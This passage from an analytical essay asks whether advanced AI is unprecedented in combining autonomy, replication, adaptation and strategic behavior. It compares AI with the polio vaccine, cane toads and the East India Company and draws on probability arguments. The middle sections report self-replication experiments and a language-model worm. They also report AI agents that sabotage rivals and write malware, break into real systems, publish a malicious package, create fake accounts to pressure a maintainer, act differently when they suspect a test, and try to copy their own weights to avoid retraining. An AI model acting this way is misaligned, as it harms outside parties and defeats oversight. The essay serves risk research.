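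Sabin made the polio vaccine by modifying a wild virus, and evolution then restored an old ability instead of producing a new one. Both facts make the vaccine less surprising as a precedent. It is still an artifact, because people produced the weakened strains on purpose and distributed them worldwide. Its overall record is tolerable, given that polio paralyzed roughly 350,000 people in 1988, but the original vaccine's safety depended on a weakness that the virus could lose by adapting.

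### Cane toads and dogs

Cane toads show how adaptation can change the speed of an invasion. Sugar-industry scientists released them near Cairns in 1935. In a 2006 paper in *Nature*, Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that the front had advanced about 10 kilometers a year from the 1940s to the 1960s but was now advancing more than 50 kilometers a year. The first toads to reach a site near Darwin had longer legs for their size than later arrivals, and longer-legged toads traveled farther. When the team later raised young toads from different regions under the same conditions, those whose parents came from the front moved farther, so the difference was at least partly inherited.

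Ordinary natural selection may not fully explain why the toads became faster. Richard Shine and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the fastest toads collect at the front simply because they are fast, and then breed with one another. Their young can be faster still, even if speed doesn't help them survive. Some large toads at the front had arthritis of the spine, which suggests that speed harmed them.

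Because the toads' spread accelerated, an early forecast would have been much too slow. At 10 kilometers a year, they would have taken 180 years to cover the roughly 1,800 kilometers from Cairns to the border of Western Australia. They crossed the border in 2009, after 74 years.

Toads are wild animals, so they don't count against premise 2, but dogs might. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, partly for their behavior, and many dogs live and breed without owners. They also learn quickly. In a 2017 experiment by Marianne Heberlein and colleagues, dogs could lead a person to one of several boxes of food. One partner always gave the dog the food, and another kept it. The dogs led the generous partner to the best food more often than the selfish one. They could simply have learned which person shares food, so "weak" seems the right grade for strategic behavior. But if dogs are artifacts,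 at least one artifact has long had all four properties to some degree.

### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. A letter from London often took about six months to reach India, so the Company's officers there started wars and signed treaties that its directors learned of long afterward. When Dutch rivals largely kept it out of the spice trade, the Company adapted by turning to Indian cloth, and later to taxation and opium. Its commander, Robert Clive, won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 largely because he had secretly promised the throne of Bengal to one of the opposing generals.

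In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The Company kept collecting them through the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed between one million and ten million people, depending on the estimate. By the early 1800s it had an army of around 200,000.

Whether the Company replicated is contested. It set up several regional governments, each with its own governor and army, which resembles replication, but a regional government such as Bombay's could not found another company with its own charter and shareholders. The Company remained one organization as it expanded, so Parliament could stop it by changing a single charter. Even so, stopping it took 85 years. Parliament first regulated the Company seriously in 1773, when many members of Parliament owned Company shares. The Crown took over the Company's territories only in 1858, after a large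 rebellion, and Indians remained under foreign rule.

### What remains of premise 2

Dogs are an awkward counterexample to the claim that AI is the first artifact with all four properties. Nothing in the table refutes the narrower claim that AI is the first to have all four to a high degree. Strategic behavior is the main property the earlier artifacts lack, since the polio vaccine and Ray's programs already combined replication with strong adaptation. Advanced AI would therefore be new because it adds strategic behavior and fuller autonomy to those two properties.

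The broader claim, that AI is the first entity not made of humans to combine these properties, needs the same qualification but is helped less by it. Chimpanzees challenge this claim more than rats do, because they form alliances against rivals and hide food from them. They fall short mainly because they can't model something as complicated as a government or a laboratory, so AI's novelty again lies in the level of one property.

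The remaining reading, about speed and scale, already concedes that people have all four properties, which makes human history evidence about AI.

### Should the human precedent reassure?

The way people restrain one another is somewhat reassuring. Most would-be tyrants fail. Each person has a limited lifespan and needs others to carry out any large plan, and no one is a thousand times more capable than everybody else. Humans also replicate slowly. A child takes about twenty years to become an adult and is born with none of its parents' knowledge.

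These limits have not prevented disasters. The two world wars killed well over 70 million people. Atlantic slave ships carried about 12.5 million captives from Africa. Some of the worst treatment occurred where one group had much better weapons or organization than another, as the Company eventually did in India. The reassurance therefore seems to depend on the two sides being roughly equal.

The record is far worse for other species. About two-thirds of the genera of large land mammals died out between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as people spread across the world. Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to climate. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, where people settled around 1300. Within about two centuries, all nine species of moa, large flightless birds, were gone, although the human population was probably no more than a few thousand. In 2018 Yinon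 Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild mammals make up about 4 percent of the total mass of mammals, and that people and their livestock make up the rest.

Most of this required no hatred of animals. People wanted food and land, and they could invent a hunting method and teach it to others far faster than moa could evolve a defense. An AI much more capable than people might be in a similar position relative to them, whatever its attitude toward them.

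The comparison is imperfect because moas, like Carlsmith's chimpanzees, played no part in creating humans. Some animals have also benefited from human preferences. Humpback whales have recovered in much of the ocean since governments restricted whaling, but this happened because people changed their minds, which the whales had no way to bring about.

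## How far AI systems now combine the properties

AI could put people in the position of the moa only if it had much of what people had. According to Premise 3, advanced AI has, or will have, all four properties in one system. By December 2026, researchers had observed each property in at least one AI system, and a few teams had tested several together. But the systems that copy themselves are mostly small models, while the best evidence of strategic behavior comes from large ones. Most of the copying tests also took place under conditions that made success easy.

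### Autonomy

The usual measure of how much an agent can do alone comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organization METR updates as it tests new models. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times hired professionals on most of them. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person would need. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

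OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that horizons double roughly every four months. At that pace, the best models would have reached about 11 hours by May 2026. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agents' horizons are probably now too long for those tasks to measure reliably.

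METR points out that its horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. Long unattended runs are more direct evidence of autonomy in the sense used here. A worm built by Guan and colleagues operated for seven days without human help, and Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch in incidents that Anthropic has since investigated. Duration means little on its own, since a thermostat can run unattended for years, but these systems were choosing among a great many possible actions. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and agents do worse on messier ones. Even so, the evidence for autonomy is stronger than for any of the other three properties.

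### From separate skills to self-copying

To copy itself to a new computer, a model has to complete several steps in sequence. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested the skills for these steps separately with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks covered obtaining resources, extracting a model's parameters from where they are stored, and setting the model up and keeping it running on other computers. The team concluded that none of the five leading models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the components.

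According to Air and colleagues, one of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. That is a fairly low standard, since a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt is enough to meet it. They also cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which measured replication ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

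Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade then tested the whole sequence at once. They set up two simulated machines on an isolated network, one running the agent and the other running a website with a single, easy security flaw. In one prompt, they told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working AI model there, along with the software that lets a model act. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

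| Agent | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures | Model copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% | Itself |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% | Itself |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% | Itself |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% | Qwen3.5-122B |
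| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% | Qwen3.5-122B |

The Qwen models are open-weight, and the number in each name is roughly how many billion parameters the model has. Claude and GPT models run only on computers their developers control, so they had no access to their own parameters and copied Qwen's instead. The 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the model could do the work replication requires, but it is not a rate of replication as defined here, because the copies were of a different and weaker model.

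The rates that exclude refusals better show what the models can do, since anyone determined to spread an open-weight model could reword the request or retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Those rates are still modest for the models that copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded at least half the time at every step it reached, but the chance of failure accumulated over the sequence. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy on average. To do that, each copy would need more than three attempts at a success rate of 33 percent, and about seventeen at 6 percent.

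Air and colleagues tested whether copies could make further copies by restarting successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and giving them new targets. The success rate was 9 percent for the second link in the chain and 6 percent for the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It started from one prompt, found a different flaw at each stage, and finished in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped it, though the last copy was working and could have continued.

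This chain meets the definition of replication because the copies worked and made further copies, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. If each stage had the 33 percent success rate from the earlier test, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries, so either the run was lucky or the conditions suited the model better.

The targets were also much less secure than most real ones. Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and that each stored a password where real websites seldom keep one. The prompt gave the agent the target's address, and every target had the costly chips needed to run the model. The team thinks finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of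 gigabytes across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that companies working on AI routinely move files of that size, which is true but applies to only some networks.

### A worm with a language model

The worm that ran for a week used a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the chip most AI models run on. Guan and colleagues released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had given the machines security flaws common in corporate networks. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8 percent of the network. Its longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average was about five.

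Some of these copies were incomplete. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the language model there. Small devices could not run the model, so the copies on them sent queries to an infected machine that could. These copies could spread the worm further, but only with that machine's help. The worm could keep working if it lost any one machine, because the model ran on several.

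Unlike WannaCry and NotPetya, Guan's worm worked out an approach for each target and could try another when an attempt failed. In the experiments, it read published security advisories while it ran and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training data ended. The model's parameters never changed, so the worm learned within a task rather than through selection over generations.

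Some of this adaptability came from people. Guan and colleagues describe small models as forgetful and prone to repeating failed attempts, and they wrote software that gave the model relevant technical information at the right moment. That software is part of the system, like the program around Kinniment's agents, so it doesn't count against premise 3. But a small model downloaded from the internet would need considerable extra work to behave like this worm.

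The researchers had planted flaws for the worm to find, whereas a real network would have some machines with no flaw it could use, so the 61.8 percent is not a forecast of what would happen to a company. The worm was also far slower than Slammer, taking days to reach about 20 machines. But closing one flaw does not permanently protect a computer against this worm.

Guan and colleagues left strategic behavior out of the experiment to limit the danger of their work. They did not instruct the worm to hide its tracks and gave it no tools for doing so. The result therefore can't show how well a small model could deceive the people trying to remove it.

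### Small models on cheap devices

Both of these experiments relied on machines with GPUs, which are still a small share of the computers on the internet. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post that Anthropic published on October 12, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could replicate on household electronics. They concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, though the number of copies might take days to double.

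The researchers' evidence came from separate tests. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes.

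The copying test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. The researchers planted a worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order.

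Zhou and Freeman also let small models leave notes for later copies. The success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to 84 percent in the best later one. Unlike rats or bacteria, copies with notes can both learn within a lifetime and pass on what they learn. Replication made adaptation more effective here, although the test covered only one part of the copying process.

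Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, said the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. His reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the programs, and that the researchers told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines open, without a login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

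It matters less than Kurtzer suggests that people launched the programs, since people also launched Slammer and the Morris worm, and both replicated. Because the models were instructed to spread, the test doesn't show whether a model would try to copy itself unprompted, but a model that can follow such an instruction is able to copy itself. Kurtzer's point about the open machines is stronger. Anyone could have entered them, so the test measured what a model can do once it is inside. Zhou and Freeman concede this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success.

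A more serious problem for the claim of self-replication is that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. The imitation devices were too small to run it, so it directed the worm's spread to all eight machines from a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the directed spread, whereas Zhou and Freeman say a true replicator of this kind could not be stopped that way. They roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate.

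### Agents with conflicting tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* described an experiment that, unlike the copying tests, required a model to anticipate an opponent. The experiment was inspired by behavior the company had seen in actual use. The researchers ran three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines, told each to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, and watched for four hours. The instances did not know about one another at first, and at most one of them could succeed.

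SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that every model came to treat the others as deliberately blocking its work. Some agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Others gave up, or recognized that their instructions conflicted and stopped fighting. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while older models more often won by force or never resolved the conflict. But the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before negotiating.

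The agents in one of Anthropic's tests behaved strategically by the definition used here. They disguised code as a rival's work, which only makes sense if the rival might otherwise remove it, and they negotiated from a position of control, a familiar human tactic. They also changed tactics as their rivals responded, unlike a device such as Volkswagen's software. In another Anthropic test, agents in a simulated market began coordinating their minimum prices within a few rounds and kept matching prices after the researchers removed their means of communication.

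ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) reports that Claude agents wrote self-replicating malware. Only the malware was copied, not Claude's parameters. The episode is still important because the agents had been told to rewrite some software, and nobody had told them to make anything that spreads. They wrote a self-copying program as a means of completing that task.

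### Incidents on real systems

Models have also gone beyond the limits of tests and affected people who had no part in them. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during exercises built by a partner company. Claude's task was to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection on. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts these incidents with one at OpenAI, where models got online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

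In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install software. It needed an e-mail address to register, and it first tried to find money for a phone number that would let it open an e-mail account. When that failed, it found a free e-mail service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model adapted by finding a way around the obstacles that mattered, but it did not replicate, since neither it nor a copy of it moved to those fifteen systems.

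It is harder to judge whether Mythos 5 was behaving strategically. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, despite good evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident and made it more obvious that the environment was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When asked about the incident afterward, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. One would expect this difference from a strategic system, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic also found the model's answers inconsistent.

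A clearer case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access on and safeguards off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Fake accounts are useful only for deceiving people to influence how they respond. The institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says no harm resulted. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that several Anthropic agents coordinated in this case.

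When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement is therefore difficult to interpret, since they may have attacked less because they suspected a test, much as Volkswagen's cars performed well when they detected one.

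### One system or several

The table sets out which properties each test or incident showed and who had set the goal.

| | Autonomy | Replication | Adaptation | Strategic behavior | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues' worm | Seven days | Yes, though some copies relied on models elsewhere | Yes | Left out on purpose | Researchers': spread |
| Air and colleagues' four-machine chain | Under three hours | Yes | Some: a different flaw each time | Not tested | Researchers': spread |
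| Zhou and Freeman's eight devices | Yes | Of the worm, not of the model directing it | Shown separately, with notes | Not tested | Researchers': spread |
| Claude agents with conflicting tasks | Four hours | Only of a program they wrote | Yes | Yes | Researchers': rewrite software |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | 10 to 34 hours | No | Yes | Doubtful | Testers': complete an exercise |
| Mythos 5 and the software maintainer | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Testers': a cybersecurity test |

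Guan's worm is the closest match to premise 3, as it combines three of the four properties. None of the systems in the table had all four, partly because of how researchers design tests. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses self-replication and strategic deception separately. That is a sensible way to measure how good a model is at each, but it can't show what happens when a model has both.

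Size is also a practical obstacle to combining strategic behavior with replication. The models that copied themselves in Air's experiments had between 27 billion and 122 billion parameters. Nolan reports that some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion. At the same storage per parameter as Qwen3.5-122B, such a model would take up about 5,000 gigabytes and need a data center to run. Mythos 5 showed the clearest strategic behavior, but moving itself would be much harder for a model of that class than for a small Qwen model.

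Two systems could have all four properties between them even if neither has all four alone. The agents in the August test were autonomous, adaptive and strategic, while the malware they wrote replicated. The properties were split similarly between Conficker and its human creators. In Anthropic's test, however, both halves were software, so a defender of premise 3 could reasonably count them as one artifact. A stronger model could also install a weaker one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Qwen. In either case, the copies would not have the abilities of the system that made them. If someone shut down the Claude agents, their malware might keep spreading, but it could no longer change its tactics in response to opponents.

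Anderson argues that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group, as happened with the trading programs in the Flash Crash. He cites a case in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Such a group can behave strategically even if most of its members do little planning. Whether it counts as one system is partly a matter of definition, but a group whose members all run on one company's computers differs from a worm, which can keep running after losing any machine.

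Premise 3 is not yet true, at least for a single system, but it looks plausible as a forecast. Claude's success rate at installing a working model rose from 6 percent to 81 percent within nine months, and the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 within months of its release. If small models also acquire the strategic abilities of today's large ones, size will no longer be an obstacle. The evidence on copying supports that further step only indirectly, because installing software and deceiving people are different skills.

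The three copying experiments also don't show that models want to spread, because the researchers gave them that goal. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025. But models sometimes try to copy themselves when circumstances give them a reason. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own parameters in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without those documents. Because the researchers created these circumstances deliberately, the experiment shows that such behavior is possible but gives little indication of how common it would be.

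None of these tests or incidents is known to have left a copy of a model running outside the control of its developers or testers. Some did real damage outside the test environment. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. But a model needs computers to keep running outside that control, and the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation includes earning the money to pay for them. Mythos 5 could not even get the money for a phone number. Guan's worm avoided the need for money by running on computers it had taken over, but the researchers had made sure that the network contained security flaws.

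## When a combination defeats an inference from its parts

Evidence about the parts of a system is often, but not always, good evidence about the whole. Suppose the forecast in premise 3 comes true and a single AI system has all four properties. Somebody could still argue that worms, viruses and cigarette companies are good evidence about it. People have lived with autonomous machines, replicators, things that adapt and organizations that plan, so a system that is all of these at once may just combine familiar problems. The simplest proof that this kind of reasoning can fail uses ten chess players.

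### Carnap's chess tournament

In an example the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised in 1950, ten players enter a tournament, and each has the same chance of winning. Wesley Salmon used it in *Confirmation and Relevance* (1975) to show how unreliable our intuitions about evidence are.

| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Five of the ten players are men, so the chance that a man won is 1/2. If you learn that a local player won, the chance rises to 3/5, because three of the five locals are men. If you learn instead that a junior won, it also rises to 3/5, because three of the five juniors are men. Although each fact alone raises the chance, learning both lowers it to 1/3, because only one of the three local juniors is a man.

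A person who treated the two facts as separate pieces of evidence would get this badly wrong. She would start at even odds, multiply by 1.5 for "local" (three men to two women) and by 1.5 again for "junior", and get 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent. This assumes that being local and being a junior are unrelated among the men and also among the women. Three of the men are local and three are juniors, but only one is both, though we would expect 1.8 if the two were unrelated. Among the women, the same two are both local and juniors, and the rest are neither. Schlosshauer and Wheeler (2011), in *Focused Correlation, Confirmation, and the Jigsaw Puzzle of Variable Evidence*, study a measure of this effect, which compares how closely pieces of evidence go together overall with how closely they go together if the hypothesis is true. The separate rates of 3/5 and 3/5 are not enough to calculate it.

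If "a man wins" stands for "people contain the system", and the two facts stand for two of the system's properties, the example shows that a good record of containing systems with either property doesn't guarantee a good record with systems that have both. Conversely, the chance that a woman wins falls from 1/2 to 2/5 given either fact alone but rises to 2/3 given both, so two properties that are each worrying could be reassuring together. Logic alone is therefore no reason to expect a combination to be worse than its parts.

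Salmon found these possibilities shocking, but he admitted that he knew of no real case in the history of science. There are a few in ordinary life. For example, bleach and ammonia are each reasonably safe cleaners, but mixing them produces a poisonous gas. Salmon reasoned that if scientists don't run into such cases, it must be because they know more about their evidence than that each piece supports the hypothesis. For AI, the equivalent would be knowing why people managed to contain the earlier systems.

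### Rebutting and undercutting

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the support evidence gives to a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, an object looks red to you, and then you learn that red lights are shining on it. Its appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is red, but the lights don't suggest that it isn't, since red things also look red under red light. A rebutting defeater would be a friend telling you that they had seen the object in daylight and it was white.

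The record of earlier systems gives some support to the conclusion that people will contain AI. A model that escaped and survived every attempt to remove it would rebut that conclusion. Finding that AI combines properties that earlier systems had separately would normally only undercut the record's support for it. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of containment at 50 percent before she looked at the record and at 95 percent afterward. If she then decides that the record has no bearing on AI, she should go back to 50 percent, not down to 5. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the record has no bearing, she should end up at 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50, or 77 percent.

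The chess tournament is consistent with this, because the combination could push the chance below where it started only because we could count the local juniors. A combination can rebut a conclusion when somebody has examples of it, or understands how it works well enough to predict the result without them. If AI is the first of its kind, there are no examples, so anyone who wants to go from "less sure" to "probably harmful" has to explain how the properties would defeat the barriers.

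Undercutting also makes the starting point matter more. A forecaster who has the moa in mind, and thinks that far more capable agents usually get what they want, might have started at 20 percent. She and the first forecaster can agree that the record is worthless and still end up 30 points apart. Much of the disagreement about AI probably comes from differences in what people expected before they considered the precedents, and debating the precedents hides those differences.

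Philosophers still disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon claims that an undercutting defeater works only if the person also has a belief about what their original belief is based on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this and defends Pollock's account. On either view, undercutting one source of confidence does not undercut the others.

### Causes that add and causes that don't

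Inferring what a combination will do from its parts is much riskier in some cases than in others. John Stuart Mill drew the basic distinction in the nineteenth century in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, it ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Even causes that cancel out can add in this sense. When a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it, each does as much as it would have done alone. Chemical combinations don't add in this way. Water has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and some pairs of liquids turn solid the moment they mix.

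A forecaster who knows the parts can calculate the result of an untried combination if their effects add. If they combine as in chemistry, Mill thought, she has to try the combination to find out. He regarded adding as the general rule and called the other case "special and exceptional". He also noticed that a single combination can be of both kinds, because a compound always weighs as much as its elements together, however strange its other properties are. Similarly, a thousand copies of a model use a thousand times as much electricity as one copy doing the same work, whatever else changes when they cooperate.

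Mill makes the distinction less tidy by noting that more of the same cause can have a new kind of effect. A certain amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much breaks it down chemically. This helps people who think AI is new only in its speed and scale, because they can still hold that its effects are new in kind.

Mill also remarked that chemists could not predict the result of a new combination "in the present state of our knowledge". He hoped that they would one day find the laws that connect a compound to its elements, and to a large extent they have. Chemists can now calculate many properties of a molecule before anyone has made it. So a combination may surprise only people who don't know how its parts interact.

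### The reference class problem

A forecaster who doesn't know how the parts affect each other usually relies on rates from past cases, and must choose which cases to use. Any new case belongs to many reference classes, often with different rates. An insurer may have good figures for smokers and for marathon runners, but hardly any for people who are both. The choice of class makes a large difference even when the question is fairly narrow. A biologist estimating the chance that an introduced species would become a problem might have said 1 in 100 based on Williamson and Brown's samples, or 1 in 4 based on Jeschke and Strayer's vertebrates.

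Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the chess tournament, that class is local juniors, and the advice works well because there are three of them. But no earlier artifact had all four properties to a high degree, so for AI the narrowest class is empty. The forecaster has to use a broader class, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which property to drop. If she keeps replication and adaptation, the class contains the polio vaccine and the cane toad. If she keeps autonomy and strategic behavior, it contains the East India Company. If she allows systems made of people, it also contains human beings, whose record with other species is mostly dreadful.

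Carnap's example shows that relying on the broader classes isn't safe even when they agree. The rate is 3/5 for locals and 3/5 for juniors, but that rate is wrong for local juniors. Collecting more precedents that each have one property can therefore make a forecaster more confident without making her more accurate. She would do better to find out what produced the rates, which for containment means the barriers.

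### Two barriers and a third

Suppose two barriers protect people from a system. Each stops 95 percent of cases, but barrier A stops none if the system can adapt, and barrier B stops none if it can replicate. The barriers fail independently, so a system with neither property gets past both in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or 1 in 400. The last column adds barrier C, which stops 95 percent of cases whether or not the system has either property.

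| Properties of the system | Contained by A and B | Contained by A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| Adaptation only | 95% | 99.75% |
| Replication only | 95% | 99.75% |
| Both | 0% | 95% |

Suppose a system that only adapts can get past barrier A but still faces barrier B, while a system that only replicates can get past B but still faces A. People contain 95 percent of each kind. Neither barrier can stop a system that does both. A historian who studied ten thousand systems of each kind would find the same reassuring 95 percent for both, and studying ten thousand more of each would not change that figure.

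The third barrier changes the result almost completely, although the two properties defeat A and B exactly as before. Backups are this type of barrier against some kinds of damage. Proponents of the combination claim therefore have to show both that two properties defeat two barriers and that there were no other barriers.

With only two barriers, a careful historian could have predicted the danger, but only by comparing failures instead of successes. Among 10,000 systems with neither property, 25 escape. Among 10,000 with one property, 500 escape, which is 20 times as many. If the second property also multiplies escapes by 20, all 10,000 systems with both will escape, which is correct. A historian who added instead of multiplying would have started with 25 and added 475 for each property, predicting 975 escapes and about 90 percent contained. Whether two properties seem to interact therefore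 depends partly on whether one expected their effects to add or to multiply. Because a low failure rate can be misleading, how much each property raises the rate is often more informative than whether it is still low.

The example is deliberately extreme. Suppose each property only weakens its barrier, so that the barrier stops 50 percent of systems rather than 95. People would then contain 97.5 percent of systems with one property and still contain 75 percent of those with both. The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Barriers that tend to fail at the same time protect people less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. The assumption failed for the HIV drugs in Feder's trial, where far more patients developed resistance than independence implied.

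One property can also weaken another. Guan's worm could adapt because it used a language model, but it was far slower than Slammer because it had to work out an approach for each target. A worm like Guan's is harder to stop with a patch, but its slowness makes it easier for people to stop if they respond quickly. A forecaster who simply added together the dangers of each property would have overestimated the threat in that respect.

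### The objection from cheap uniqueness

The main objection to the combination claim is that being the first of a kind is very easy. If engineers describe every device by 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Even if people had already made half a million devices, no two of them alike, most combinations would still be untried, so a new device could easily be unprecedented. If that were a reason to disregard experience with old technology, people could rarely use it to predict anything about new technology, yet they do so all the time.

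Patents give some idea of how common new combinations are. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) covers American patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each patent with codes, from a set of about 161,000, for the technologies that make it new. The paper found that 77 percent of patents had at least two codes, and that about 60 percent of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had. That 60 percent share stayed roughly constant for almost two hundred years. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, so most inventors since then have been rearranging technologies that already existed. For example, an inkjet printer depends on placing tiny bits of matter precisely, which people had already learned to do for other purposes.

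The 60 percent figure needs two qualifications. The law grants patents only for new things, so patented inventions are more novel than the average product. The codes are also very fine-grained, so a new combination of them may be a minor variation on an old device. Both points favor the objection, because they show how little a new combination needs to involve. Millions of patents introduced a new combination, and few people would say that each one left its users with no relevant experience to draw on.

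A related worry is that writers choose which properties to list. Anyone who already believes something is special can look for features that nothing else shares, and will find some. Joy, Carlsmith, Kinniment's team, and Suleyman and Bhaskar all thought the technology they were writing about was unusually dangerous, but they gave four different lists. If only AI has all the properties on one of these lists, that is weak evidence by itself, though the differences between the lists don't show that any of them is wrong.

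I think the best reply is to concede the objection and make a narrower claim.

A combination matters only if its parts interact, so a proponent has to explain which property disables which barrier and why the remaining barriers would not be enough. For most inventions, nobody can give such an explanation. The four properties also allow only 16 combinations, and earlier systems already cover several of them. Cane toads, for example, had every property except strategic behavior. We already know how barriers have performed against the other three properties, often poorly, so the useful question is how adding strategic behavior changes that performance.

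### The chance of having all four

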